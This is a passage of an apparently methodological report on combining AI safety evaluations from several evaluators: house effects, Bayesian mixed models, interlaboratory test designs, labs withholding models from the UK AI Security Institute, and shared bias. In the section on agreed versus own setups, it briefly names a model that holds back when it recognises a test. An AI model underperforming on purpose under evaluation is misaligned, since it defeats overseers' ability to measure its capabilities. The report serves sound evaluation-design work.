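Reviewers usually want at least ten studies of varied sizes before they trust a funnel plot. Three AI evaluations of 500 tasks each would appear as three dots at the same height. Even with more reports, a plot could be lopsided without anyone hiding results. Evaluators with little money may run fewer tasks and also elicit less from the model, which would fill the low-scoring corner of the plot and leave the high-scoring corner empty. Random-effects pooling gives small studies relatively more weight, so when the plot is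 lopsided, their biases have more effect on the pooled result.

Selection models are a more formal method that uses a rule for how the chance of publication depends on the result, for example that significant findings are always published and others are published half the time. The analyst uses this rule to estimate what the average would have been if every result had been published. Estimating the rule from the data takes many studies. With three or four reports, the analyst has to assume the rule, so the corrected average largely reflects that assumption.

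A simpler calculation is more useful for a small pool. Suppose the analyst knows that a third evaluator tested the model from the hacking example but never published. The two published scores average 66%, so the missing score would have to be below 48% to bring the simple average of all three under 60%. If nobody thinks a tuned harness with $100 per task could score that low, the missing report wouldn't change the conclusion.

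### When labs don't submit a model

Sometimes an evaluation is missing because the evaluator never got the model. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI in September 2026. A likely reason became public two weeks later. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to some American organisations. The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

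The US government reversed its position within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models but wouldn't promise that the access would last.

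If a company withholds only the models it expects to do badly in a safety test, pooling the published results will make its models look too safe. But an American official described the September request as a policy for every new frontier model. If that's accurate, the refusals are weak evidence of how dangerous these particular models were.

Refusing an evaluator access to a model can distort the pooled result even when the refusal has nothing to do with the scores, because it changes which evaluators are included. In the earlier example of three evaluators, the house effects were +1 for A, −7 for B and +6 for C. If C loses access to the next model, the average of A and B will be 3 points lower than the average of all three would have been. Someone following the pooled figure over time would see progress slow down, or even reverse, only because C was missing. Subtracting the estimated house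 effects before pooling prevents this to the extent that those estimates are reliable.

A combined report should therefore list the evaluations that would normally have happened but didn't, with any stated reason. This is easier if evaluators announce their tests in advance. The institutes in the 2024 pilot discussed registering experiments beforehand and agreeing on how to report negative results. A register would at least let outsiders distinguish a test that nobody planned from one that was cancelled or left unpublished.

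## Fit one statistical model to task-level results

Suppose evaluators A and B each test the same AI model on 100 tasks. A runs 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and B runs 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. The model solves 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones with both evaluators, so A reports 70% and B reports 40%. Someone who sees only these totals could mistake the 30-point gap for a difference in house effects, when it comes entirely from the mix of tasks.

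If evaluators share a row of data for each run, listing the model, task, evaluator and outcome, an analyst can estimate task difficulties, model abilities and house effects together. It then matters little that the evaluators ran different subsets of the tasks. The analyst can also find individual tasks on which one evaluator's results differ unusually from the others'.

### The equation

The outcome of each run is a success or a failure, so the equation describes the log-odds of success:

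log-odds of success = model ability − task difficulty + evaluator effect + model-by-evaluator interaction

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%.

| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model ability | How well the model does across tasks and evaluators | 1.0 |
| Task difficulty | How hard the task is for every model | 0.5 |
| Evaluator effect | The house effect, which raises or lowers all models equally | −0.4 |
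| Model-by-evaluator interaction | How much better this model does with this evaluator than the other terms predict | +0.2 |

In the example, the log-odds are 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3, a 57% chance of success. Without the two evaluator terms, they would be 0.5, a 62% chance.

The interaction can change rankings because, unlike a house effect, it doesn't cancel out when the same evaluators test both models. If an evaluator counts refusals as failures and only one model refuses, the interaction term captures most of the resulting drop in that model's score.

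Evaluators can also differ on particular tasks. Seah and colleagues describe a hacking task whose instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py". The mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. If only one evaluator had used the faulty instructions, an extra task-by-evaluator term would have captured the effect, and analysts would have known which transcripts to read. If every evaluator had used them, the task would just have looked harder than it was.

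To convert an ability into a success rate, the analyst takes the tasks named in the target, sets the evaluator terms to the chosen reference, calculates the chance of success on each task and averages those chances. Averaging the difficulties first gives the wrong answer. For example, a model with an ability of 3 has a 95% chance of success on tasks of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on tasks of difficulty 4, so its success rate on an even mixture is 61%. Using the average difficulty of 2 would give 73%.

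### Partial pooling

Ten models and five evaluators give 50 interactions, and some will be based on only a handful of runs. Estimating each interaction separately would mostly measure luck, while leaving them all out would assume that no evaluator's setup suits one model better than another. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two, as it was for graders and single house effects. The fit assumes that the interactions follow a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its width from all the data. Evaluator effects and task difficulties each have their own curve.

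Suppose interactions are typically about 0.35 in size, and a model does 0.9 better with evaluator C than the other terms predict. If C ran 20 tasks, the standard error is about 0.45 and the estimated interaction shrinks to 0.34. If C ran 500 tasks, the standard error is about 0.09 and the estimate is 0.84.

The bell curve is a poor assumption when one evaluator elicits much better performance than the rest, because partial pooling pulls that evaluator's estimated effect towards those of the weaker majority. To estimate an AI model's best performance, the analyst should use the strongest evaluator as the reference or replace the bell curve with the one-sided distribution for elicitation shortfalls.

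### The same problem in exam marking

If the model includes only ability and difficulty, it is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for educational tests. The many-facet Rasch model adds the marker's severity. Exam boards can use it to adjust a candidate's result when an unusually harsh marker read the essay, provided the markers have enough candidates or questions in common.

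Unlike an essay marker, an AI evaluator elicits the performance it grades, so the evaluator effect mixes elicitation with grading. Evaluators could separate the two by grading some of one another's transcripts, because any difference in scores on the same transcript must come from the graders. In the basic many-facet model, each marker is also equally severe with every candidate. That is too simple for AI evaluators, whose harnesses often suit some AI models better than others.

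### What UK AISI and NIST have tried

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents UK AISI's software for fitting equations of this kind. The software was first tried on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. Claude got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is about 78%, mostly because there were so many reasoning questions. HiBayES treats coding and reasoning as two examples of a wider set of subjects and puts Claude's overall performance halfway between its performance on each.

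Averaging the two subject scores would have given nearly the same figure, but Luettgau and colleagues argue that it wouldn't have given a reliable error bar. HiBayES and ordinary significance tests also showed the same differences between the two AI models. With thousands of questions, HiBayES mainly improved the estimate of uncertainty.

The second dataset was closer to a dangerous-capability test. It contained 11,650 runs by four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten runs of each task in each setup. On most tasks a model either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial version of the equation, which gives each task its own success rate, predicted this pattern better than the usual binomial version. In the fit, more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level but didn't clearly help o1 on the hardest tasks.

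An evaluator effect could be added to the equation in the same way as reasoning effort, but the published examples don't include one. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. GAIA only partly tests that advice, because there were few data points per task but many overall.

In the government institutes' third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues applied HiBayES to runs by three of the institutes. Their best equation grouped tasks within benchmarks and had terms for the model, token budget, tools, prompt, temperature, and the interaction of model and temperature, but not for the institute. An institute term would have been hard to estimate because the institutes varied different settings. Except in the baseline runs, a gap between two institutes could come from those settings.

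HiBayES (Luettgau et al.) treats two models as performing equally if the 95% interval for one lies completely inside the interval for the other. This rule shouldn't be used to compare evaluators, because an evaluator that solves five of ten tasks has an interval of roughly 23% to 77%, which contains almost any other evaluator's result. It is safer to calculate an interval for the difference between two evaluators' results and check whether it excludes every difference large enough to matter.

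In the US standards agency's AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues tested this approach on more AI models. They fitted generalised linear mixed models, the general term for equations with partially pooled effects of this kind, to simulated data and to 22 frontier AI models' answers to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models gave about the same estimates of accuracy on all similar questions as simple averages did, but with narrower intervals.

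The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how results vary between questions and AI models. NIST says the fitted statistical model provides some ways to check these assumptions. It also estimates each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted how hard each question was for them.

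The fit can also show where further runs would be useful. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading tables and one on spotting invalid logic. According to NIST, results on the table task varied more between questions but less between runs of the same question. Repeating the table questions would therefore add less information than repeating the logic questions. The data came from a single evaluation programme, so they contained no house effects to estimate.

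### How reliable are rankings across harnesses?

The best evidence on interactions comes from Hardy and colleagues' study of harnesses. They used generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists set out in 1972 for test scores. It splits the variation in scores into parts, such as differences between candidates, questions and markers, and calculates how reliable a test with more questions or markers would be.

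The study covers 22 agent benchmarks. Nine come from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard and supply nearly all the runs, and 13 come from a smaller collection called Harbor Index. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the formula is:

reliability = M ÷ (M + MT/t + MH/h + R/(t × h))

- M is the variance in ability between models.
- MT is the variance of the model-by-task interaction.
- MH is the variance of the model-by-harness interaction.
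- R is the remaining variance between runs, about 3.3 in a logistic equation.
- t and h are the numbers of tasks and harnesses.

The harness effect itself is left out because it raises or lowers every model equally. Suppose M is 0.6, MT is 0.8 and MH is 0.4, and every model attempts 100 tasks with each of two harnesses. The reliability is then 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.008 + 0.2 + 0.0165), or 0.73. Nearly all the error is the 0.2 from MH, which adding tasks can't reduce.

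| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.75 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.82 |

Halving the tasks and doubling the harnesses costs no extra runs and improves the ranking more than any number of extra tasks.

In rankings of model-and-harness pairs, differences between harnesses also count as signal. If the harness effect has a variance of 0.6 and the task-by-harness interaction has a variance of 1.1, the signal variance is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6. The error variance is (0.8 + 1.1 + 3.3) ÷ 100 = 0.052, so the reliability is 0.97.

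The real benchmarks show the same contrast:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Model-and-harness pairs | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published research | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | Writes scientific code | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses scientific data | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
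| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes software faults | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | Does varied tasks with tools | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | Finds information online | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Uses live websites | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Unlimited tasks would help most on τ-bench Airline, where the gain is still only about 0.10. Hardy and colleagues also found that harnesses often change which tasks a model solves without much changing how many it solves. They estimate an 84% probability that task results vary more between harnesses than between models.

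If the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

The fitted abilities also agreed with model rankings on four outside benchmarks better than simple average scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. But three of those comparisons had only six or seven models, and chance could explain the improvement on each benchmark.

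These reliabilities depend on the models being compared. If the models are nearly equal, M is small and the reliability is low, however good the benchmark. The harness estimates are also much less certain than the number of runs suggests. Eleven of the 13 harnesses appeared on only one benchmark. In the combined fit, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the harness effects ran from 0.06 to 1.74 in log-odds. At a success rate of 50%, a harness effect of one standard deviation could therefore change the rate by less than 2 percentage points or by about 35.

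### If "evaluator" replaces "harness"

Hardy and colleagues didn't compare organisations, so applying their results to evaluators is an analogy. The algebra still applies if the equation has the same form. A constant house effect cancels out of a ranking when every evaluator tests every model, but model-by-evaluator interactions remain. With the variances in the worked case, two evaluators couldn't rank models with a reliability above 0.75, however many tasks they ran. Adding two more evaluators would raise that limit to 0.86.

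The study's numbers don't apply to differences between evaluators. Evaluators differ in budgets and graders as well as harnesses, which could make the interactions larger. But some may share a harness, which could make the interactions smaller. Many of the study's comparisons were also between a general-purpose harness and one built for the benchmark, and two evaluators' setups may not differ in that way.

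High reliability would also be less useful for model-and-evaluator pairs than it is for model-and-harness pairs. A developer may sell a model with its harness, so a ranking of those pairs can help a buyer. But nobody deploys a model together with an evaluator, so a reliability of 0.97 for model-and-evaluator pairs would show only that each evaluator could largely repeat its own results on new tasks.

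The advice to spread tasks over many benchmarks also needs care. Adding airline customer service tasks to a set of hacking tests might make the overall ranking more reliable, but it would no longer be a ranking of hacking ability.

### Check whether the data support the answer

Statistical software will usually produce estimates for an equation like this, however poor the data. Most Bayesian programs draw samples from several starting points, and Luettgau and colleagues advise checking that the resulting estimates agree. Agreement shows that the calculation worked, but the data may still be inadequate for answering the question.

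The analyst should first check whether the data are connected by drawing a dot for each model and each evaluator and joining the pairs that appear in the same run. If there is no path between two models, the analyst can't use the data to compare them. Removing each dot in turn shows which links matter most. In the Princeton data, nine models appeared on all nine benchmarks, and one harness appeared on eight of them. The remaining benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, shared a harness only with AssistantBench, so removing AssistantBench cut its harness link to the other benchmarks.

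A path between evaluators A and B isn't always enough, because if they have only one model in common, a gap between their results could be a house effect or an interaction. Tasks need a link as well. If A and B each write their own, a severe evaluator looks the same as one with hard tasks. Sharing tasks or drawing them at random from a common pool solves this problem.

Next, the analyst should change the priors, the assumptions about plausible values that a Bayesian fit starts from. Take evaluator D, which reported 70% for a model that nobody else had tested. Suppose the test is large enough to ignore noise, and the prior for the model's success rate is centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The answer then depends on the prior for D's house effect:

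| Prior standard deviation of D's house effect (log-odds) | Estimated success rate without the house effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68% | 55% to 79% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 28% to 86% |

Both rows use the same data, which fix only the sum of the model's ability and D's house effect. The priors determine the split. Priors can therefore produce estimates and intervals for contrasts that the data do not identify. Hardy and colleagues give a similar warning about disconnected parts of a leaderboard. One sign of this problem is an interval that hardly narrows once the data are included. In the first row, the standard deviation of D's house effect falls only from 0.30 to 0.29.

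Priors borrowed from another problem can also distort estimates. Luettgau and colleagues used a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds for the spread between coding and reasoning. They had thousands of answers, so the prior hardly affected their subject scores. But the house effects of +1, −7 and +6 points in the earlier example have a standard deviation of about 0.26 in log-odds near a 50% success rate. Under this prior, a spread that large has less than a 1% chance. With only three evaluators, the prior could make real house effects look much smaller than they are.

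The estimation method can matter as much as the prior. Hardy and colleagues tried five methods. Using Bayesian fits, they attributed 1% to 11% of the variation to interactions between models and tasks, depending on the benchmark, compared with 40% to 57% using a method based on distances between results. They considered the second range an upper bound, partly because the distance-based method has no separate category for unexplained variation.

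The third check is to refit the equation with each evaluator left out in turn and report the range of results for the target quantity. If a model crosses a threshold only when one evaluator is included, the report should say so. In the harness study, removing any single AI model changed little, but removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark. CORE-Bench Hard had the most runs and separated the models best, so it supplied much of the evidence.

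Finally, the analyst should predict the results of an evaluator left out of the fit. In the earlier example with three evaluators, A and B alone put model 3 at 70% if their house effects balance out. If house effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds and interactions 0.35, the 95% interval for a new evaluator's score runs from about 49% to 85%. C's score of 79% falls inside that interval, but so would a score of 50%, so testing the fit properly takes many such predictions. About 95% of the results should fall inside their 95% intervals, and the predictions should be closer to the results than a simple average of the other evaluators' scores.

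Holding back single runs is too easy a test, because other runs by the same evaluator and model remain in the data. Even accurate predictions for a new evaluator don't rule out shared bias, because that evaluator may have the same weakness as the others.

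## Design shared tests that make bias measurable

An analyst who works from published reports can compare evaluators only where their tests happen to overlap. Evaluators could create more overlap by agreeing in advance to run some of the same tests. Laboratories that measure things like lead in food have done this for decades, and AI evaluators can borrow most of their methods.

### One sample, many laboratories

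In an interlaboratory comparison, an organiser sends the same material to every laboratory, and each laboratory measures it several times. ISO 5725, the international standard for these exercises, treats each result as a sum:

result = general average + laboratory's component of bias + random error

Standards Malaysia's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2002), which reprints the general part of the standard, distinguishes two kinds of spread. Repeatability is the spread when one laboratory repeats a measurement with the same operator and equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is the spread when different laboratories measure the same material by the same method. If σr is the repeatability standard deviation and σL is the standard deviation of the laboratories' components of bias, the reproducibility standard deviation is:

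σR = √(σr² + σL²)

Two results from one laboratory should differ by more than 2.8σr in only about 1 in 20 comparisons. For results from different laboratories, the limit is 2.8σR. CIPAC's *Format for the Presentation of the Summary of the Results*, a form for studies of pesticide analysis, includes both limits.

If the material has an accepted reference value, the organiser can also check whether the group as a whole is biased. Suppose the reference value is 60, the laboratories average 55, and one laboratory gets 50. That laboratory's total bias is −10, of which −5 is common to everyone using the method and −5 is its own. For AI evaluators, these parts correspond to shared bias and a house effect measured from the group average. Without the reference value, the organiser could not detect the shared part.

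AI evaluations mostly produce passes and failures, as do tests for bacteria in food. Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, give formulas for this case. If L laboratories each test the same material n times, and laboratory i gets a positive result in a share pᵢ of its tests, then:

- σr² = n × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ (L × (n − 1))
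- σL² = variance of the pᵢ − σr² ÷ n

In one example, ten laboratories each tested for *Listeria* five times. Eight detected it every time and two detected it three times. This gives a σr² of 0.060 and a σL² of 0.016, so the laboratories' detection rates had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points after removing variation due to chance. Evaluators can use the same formulas when each of them runs the same task several times.

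Small exercises can miss real differences, though. In another example, five laboratories each ran a chemical test three times. Four got three positives and the fifth got only one, but Takeshita and Suzuki couldn't rule out chance.

### Spread that the error bars don't explain

Laboratories' results usually differ by more than their reported error bars can explain. Thompson and Ellison (2011), in *Dark uncertainty*, found this in routine chemical analysis and international comparisons, and their title has become the name for the unexplained spread. A short guide they drafted under the same title (2012) gives an example from a European exercise on lead in tuna. Based on the laboratories' error bars, the standard deviation between their results should have been 0.031 parts per million, but it was 0.122. The dark uncertainty is √(0.122² − 0.031²), or 0.118, so the error bars accounted for very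 little of the disagreement.

The guide also describes a study in which laboratories that based their error bars on their own repeat measurements were by far the most likely to be wrong by much more than they had reported. AI evaluators usually calculate error bars similarly, from the number of tasks and runs, so their error bars leave out house effects. For a set of AI evaluations, the dark uncertainty is the between-evaluator spread, τ.

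Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) show in *Titanic overconfidence* that ignoring dark uncertainty can make a pooled result look too precise. They combined three methods' measurements of lines about 13 nanometres wide, the scale of features on computer chips. The methods' results differed by up to 0.8 nanometres. The pooled result had a margin of 0.8 nanometres either way when they allowed for dark uncertainty, but as little as one fifth of that when they assumed the methods agreed.

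Estimating the size of the spread takes many participants. According to Standards Malaysia's text, if five laboratories each measure a material twice, the estimate of σR can easily be off by 60% to 70% when results vary much more between laboratories than between repeat measurements. With ten laboratories, it can be off by 40% to 45%. Most exercises use eight to fifteen laboratories. A shared test among four AI evaluators is therefore better for measuring those four house effects than for predicting how a fifth evaluator's results would differ.

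### What AI evaluators would share

The equivalent of the laboratories' material is a fixed set of tasks and a reference model that every evaluator tests. The reference should be an open-weight model, and every evaluator should run the same weights file at the same numerical precision.

Evaluators can measure house effects with far fewer questions if they use the same tasks. The earlier hypothetical test had 100 questions, with a variance of 0.15 between runs and 0.09 between questions. If two evaluators each draw their own 100 questions and run each one ten times, the difference between their scores has a chance error of 4.6 points. If they use the same 100 questions, the error falls to 1.7 points, because neither can draw an easier set. With separate questions, they would need 700 each to get the error that low. The smaller error applies only to house effects on those 100 questions, so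 the shared tasks should resemble the ones evaluators care about.

To separate the effects of grading from those of elicitation, two graders should also grade the same runs, for example 50 from each of four evaluators. If the graders disagree on 10% of the 200 runs, the difference between their pass rates has a standard error of at most 2.2 points. The graders should come from different model families, since McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that model graders recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably.

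Every evaluator should register its methods before testing begins. Reuel and colleagues treat five settings as the minimum for rerunning an agent evaluation: the temperature, the maximum output length, the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits. For a shared test, each evaluator should also register the scoring rule, the criteria for excluding a run and the results it intends to publish.

After each software change, the evaluator should retest the reference model. With ten runs of each of the 100 tasks, a score has a chance error of 1.2 points, so two scores should rarely differ by more than 3.4 points (2.8 × 1.2). If they do, the evaluator's old house effect probably no longer applies.

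ISO 5725 tells organisers to inform each laboratory of its own component of bias, but says laboratories shouldn't use it to recalibrate. This is good advice for AI evaluators too, because an evaluator that elicits more capability than the others would have to weaken its setup if it recalibrated to match them.

### Which evaluator should test which model?

Suppose evaluators A, B, C and D want to compare six models, one of which is the reference. In a diagram with a dot for each evaluator and each model, and a line for each test linking an evaluator to a model, connecting all ten dots takes at least nine tests.

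Some nine-test plans are much better than others. Suppose each test consists of 100 shared tasks run three times, which gives a chance error of 2.2 points. Differences in how well each evaluator's setup suits each model add an error of 2 points, so the total error per score is √(2.2² + 2²), or about 3 points. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (2011) relates the precision of such plans to electrical networks. If each test is a one-ohm resistor, the variance of an estimated difference between two dots is the resistance between them times the variance of one score. Resistances along a chain add up, and parallel routes lower the total.

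In a chain, A and B both test one model, B and C both test another, and C and D both test a third. Comparing A with D relies on six tests, so the error in the difference between their house effects is 3 × √6, or 7.3 points. If everyone tests the reference model instead, comparing any two evaluators relies on only two tests, and the error falls to 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, with no extra testing.

Five more tests allow two evaluators to test each of the other models:

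| Evaluator | Reference | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| B | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| D | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |

The next table compares this plan with the others. The errors are for the worst-connected pair of evaluators or models. The spare tests are those beyond the minimum of nine, and they can show whether the house effects are constant.

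| Plan | Tests | Error between two house effects | Error between two models | Spare tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 7.3 points | 8.5 points | 0 |
| Everyone tests the reference, one evaluator tests each other model | 9 | 4.2 points | 6.0 points | 0 |
| Everyone tests the reference, two evaluators test each other model | 14 | 3.0 points | 3.6 points | 5 |
| Everyone tests everything | 24 | 1.7 points | 2.1 points | 15 |

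Extra overlap is a better use of money than extra runs. If the evaluators kept the nine-test plan with a reference model but ran each task ten times, they would need 9,000 runs instead of the 4,200 in the 14-test plan. The errors would still be larger, at 3.3 points when comparing house effects and 4.7 when comparing models, because repeating a test doesn't change how well a setup suits a model.

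### The same setup, the best setup, or both

Evaluators can all run one agreed setup, or each can elicit as well as it can. Suppose the four evaluators do both with the reference model:

| Evaluator | Agreed setup | Own best setup | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 64% | 13 points |
| B | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| C | 49% | 61% | 12 points |
| D | 41% | 54% | 13 points |

With their own best setups, B and D both score about 10 points below A and C, but that column alone doesn't show why. Results from the agreed setup show that the causes differ. B scores as well as A and C on it but gains almost nothing from its own elicitation. D gains as much from its own elicitation as A and C do, but something in its computers, model hosting or grading seems to lower its score by about 9 points in both setups.

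If the evaluators had used only the agreed setup, they would have found D's problem and missed B's. They would also have missed how much the agreed setup holds the model back, because it lowers everyone's score. With only their own setups, they would have seen the full house effects but not their causes.

Using both setups still doesn't reveal errors that affect every evaluator under both, such as wrong answers in the marking scheme or a model that holds back when it recognises a test. Finding those errors requires an anchor from outside the exercise. Using both setups for every model would double the 14-test plan, but using both only for the reference model adds four tests.

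The Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes came close to the "own setup" arrangement in 2026. They gave three models the same 12 office and customer-service scenarios, ten times each, to see whether the agents leaked sensitive data (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The institutes shared the scoring criteria and grading model but built their testing software separately. The table shows the share of runs that were fully correct and fully safe.

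| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 17% | 15% |
| Singapore | B | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore | C | 23% | 27% |
| Korea | A | 21% | 20% |
| Korea | B | 36% | 32% |
| Korea | C | 19% | 18% |

Five of the six pairs agree closely. The sixth, model B on Singapore's scenarios, has a gap of 23 points, with a chance error of about 9 points. A single house effect can't explain this gap, because the other two models' scores hardly changed. It looks like an interaction between the model and the evaluator, though one large gap among six pairs is weaker evidence than it would be if this were the only pair.

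The institutes' software differed in its tools, how a simulated user talked to the agent, and the limits on each run. Any of these could have caused the gap, and a third set of runs with one agreed setup would have helped to narrow down the cause. Grading may also have contributed. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the grading model on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. A run had about ten criteria and passed only if it met all that applied, so a few errors per hundred criteria could change many overall verdicts.

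A difference in scoring rules explains most of the small gaps on Korea's scenarios. Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs there because they hit a limit, while none of Korea's runs hit one. If those runs count as failures, Singapore's figures become 20%, 33% and 17%, within 2 points of Korea's for every model.

### Cost, secrecy and ageing tests

At $100 per run, the 14-test plan would cost up to $420,000, and adding the four extra tests with an agreed setup would raise this to $540,000. At $5 per run, all 18 tests would cost up to $27,000. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Evaluators who use it in a shared test should register the stopping rule, so that nobody can stop when the score suits them.

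Some tasks are too dangerous to share widely. Evaluators can share harmless stand-ins, but a house effect measured on general chemistry may not apply to questions about chemical weapons. Alternatively, one trusted organisation could keep the tasks and run other evaluators' harnesses on its own computers. That would also remove differences in hosting, so the exercise could no longer reveal them.

In July, the US standards agency launched a programme with part of this structure, the AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026). It began with three tests and results from one model. Outside organisations supply private datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models in a closed environment so that developers can't train on the data. NIST plans to publish each score with its uncertainty, and eventually to offer hundreds of tests. The first three involve quantum dots, genomics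 and events in videos, not dangerous capabilities. According to NIST's *FAQs*, people should not expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

The programme makes models easier to compare because they all get the same data and scoring. But NIST is the only evaluator, so its house effect can't be estimated by comparing its results with another evaluator's. Letting a second evaluator run its own harness in the same closed environment would make that comparison possible.

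Shared tasks that evaluators send to companies' servers may end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can help detect this by comparing a model's scores on the shared tasks and on their own private ones. A reference model with fixed weights provides a baseline because it can't learn the shared tasks. Suppose the reference solves 50% of the shared tasks and 45% of an evaluator's private ones, so the shared tasks are about 5 points easier. If a new model solves 75% and 58%, the gap has grown to 17 points. With 100 tasks of each kind and three runs per task, the 12-point increase has a chance error of about 4.5 points. The shared tasks may have leaked, or the new model may just be better at the kinds of problem they contain. If evaluators with different private tasks all find the same increase, a leak becomes more likely. They can then replace the suspect tasks and run both the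 old and new ones on the reference model to link the two versions of the test.

Companies also withdraw models. If they withdrew the reference, evaluators in the nine-test plan would have no models in common. In the 14-test plan, the other five models would still connect all four evaluators, and the largest error between house effects would rise only from 3.0 to 4.2 points.

Developers can't withdraw an open-weight reference model, but it falls further behind the frontier each year. House effects measured on it become a poorer guide to house effects on the newest models, which gain more from large budgets. Before replacing the reference model, each evaluator should test the old and new ones side by side, which takes four extra tests.

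## Judge whether the pool beats the best single evaluator

A combined figure is useful only if it is likely to be closer to the truth than the best evaluator's figure. That depends mostly on how much error the evaluators share, because averaging can't remove shared error.

### The error of an average

Suppose k evaluators test the same model. Each score misses the target by a shared bias b, by the evaluator's own house effect and by sampling noise. If the house effects are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of τ, and the noise has a standard deviation of s, the expected squared error is:

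squared error of the average = b² + τ²/k + s²/k

The typical error is the square root of this. The table shows it in percentage points for τ = 5 and s = 1.

| Evaluators in the pool | No shared bias | Shared shortfall of 3 | Shared shortfall of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

A single thorough evaluator with more access and a better harness might fall only 2 points short of the model's best performance. Deep testing is expensive, though, so it runs fewer tasks and has a chance error of 3 points. Its typical error is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points. The pool of three has a smaller typical error if there is no shared bias, but a much larger one if the shared shortfall, b, is 10 points. The two errors are equal when b² + 8.7 = 13, which makes b about 2.1 points. Expanding the pool to a hundred evaluators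 would raise that break-even point only to 3.6.

Combining the thorough evaluator with the pool is sometimes better than using either alone. For example, with a shared shortfall of 3 points, giving the thorough evaluator 60% of the weight and the pool 40% reduces the typical error to 3.2 points. With a shared shortfall of 10 points, giving the pool any weight makes the estimate worse.

### Five evaluators can be worth one and a half

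An analyst rarely knows b for a particular model, but may have an idea of how large such errors tend to be. If shared errors are typically about 6 points in either direction, and τ and s are as before, the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of about 0.6. The number of independent evaluators that would give an equally precise average is:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

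Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent evaluators. Adding more evaluators with the same correlation can't raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

The scores alone don't show this, because the shared error moves them all together and adds nothing to the scatter. Five such scores would have a standard deviation of about 5.1 points, so the usual formula would give their average a standard error of 5.1 ÷ √5, or 2.3 points, when its typical error is 6.4. Measuring the correlation requires many cases in which the truth eventually became known.

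### How wrong polls are together

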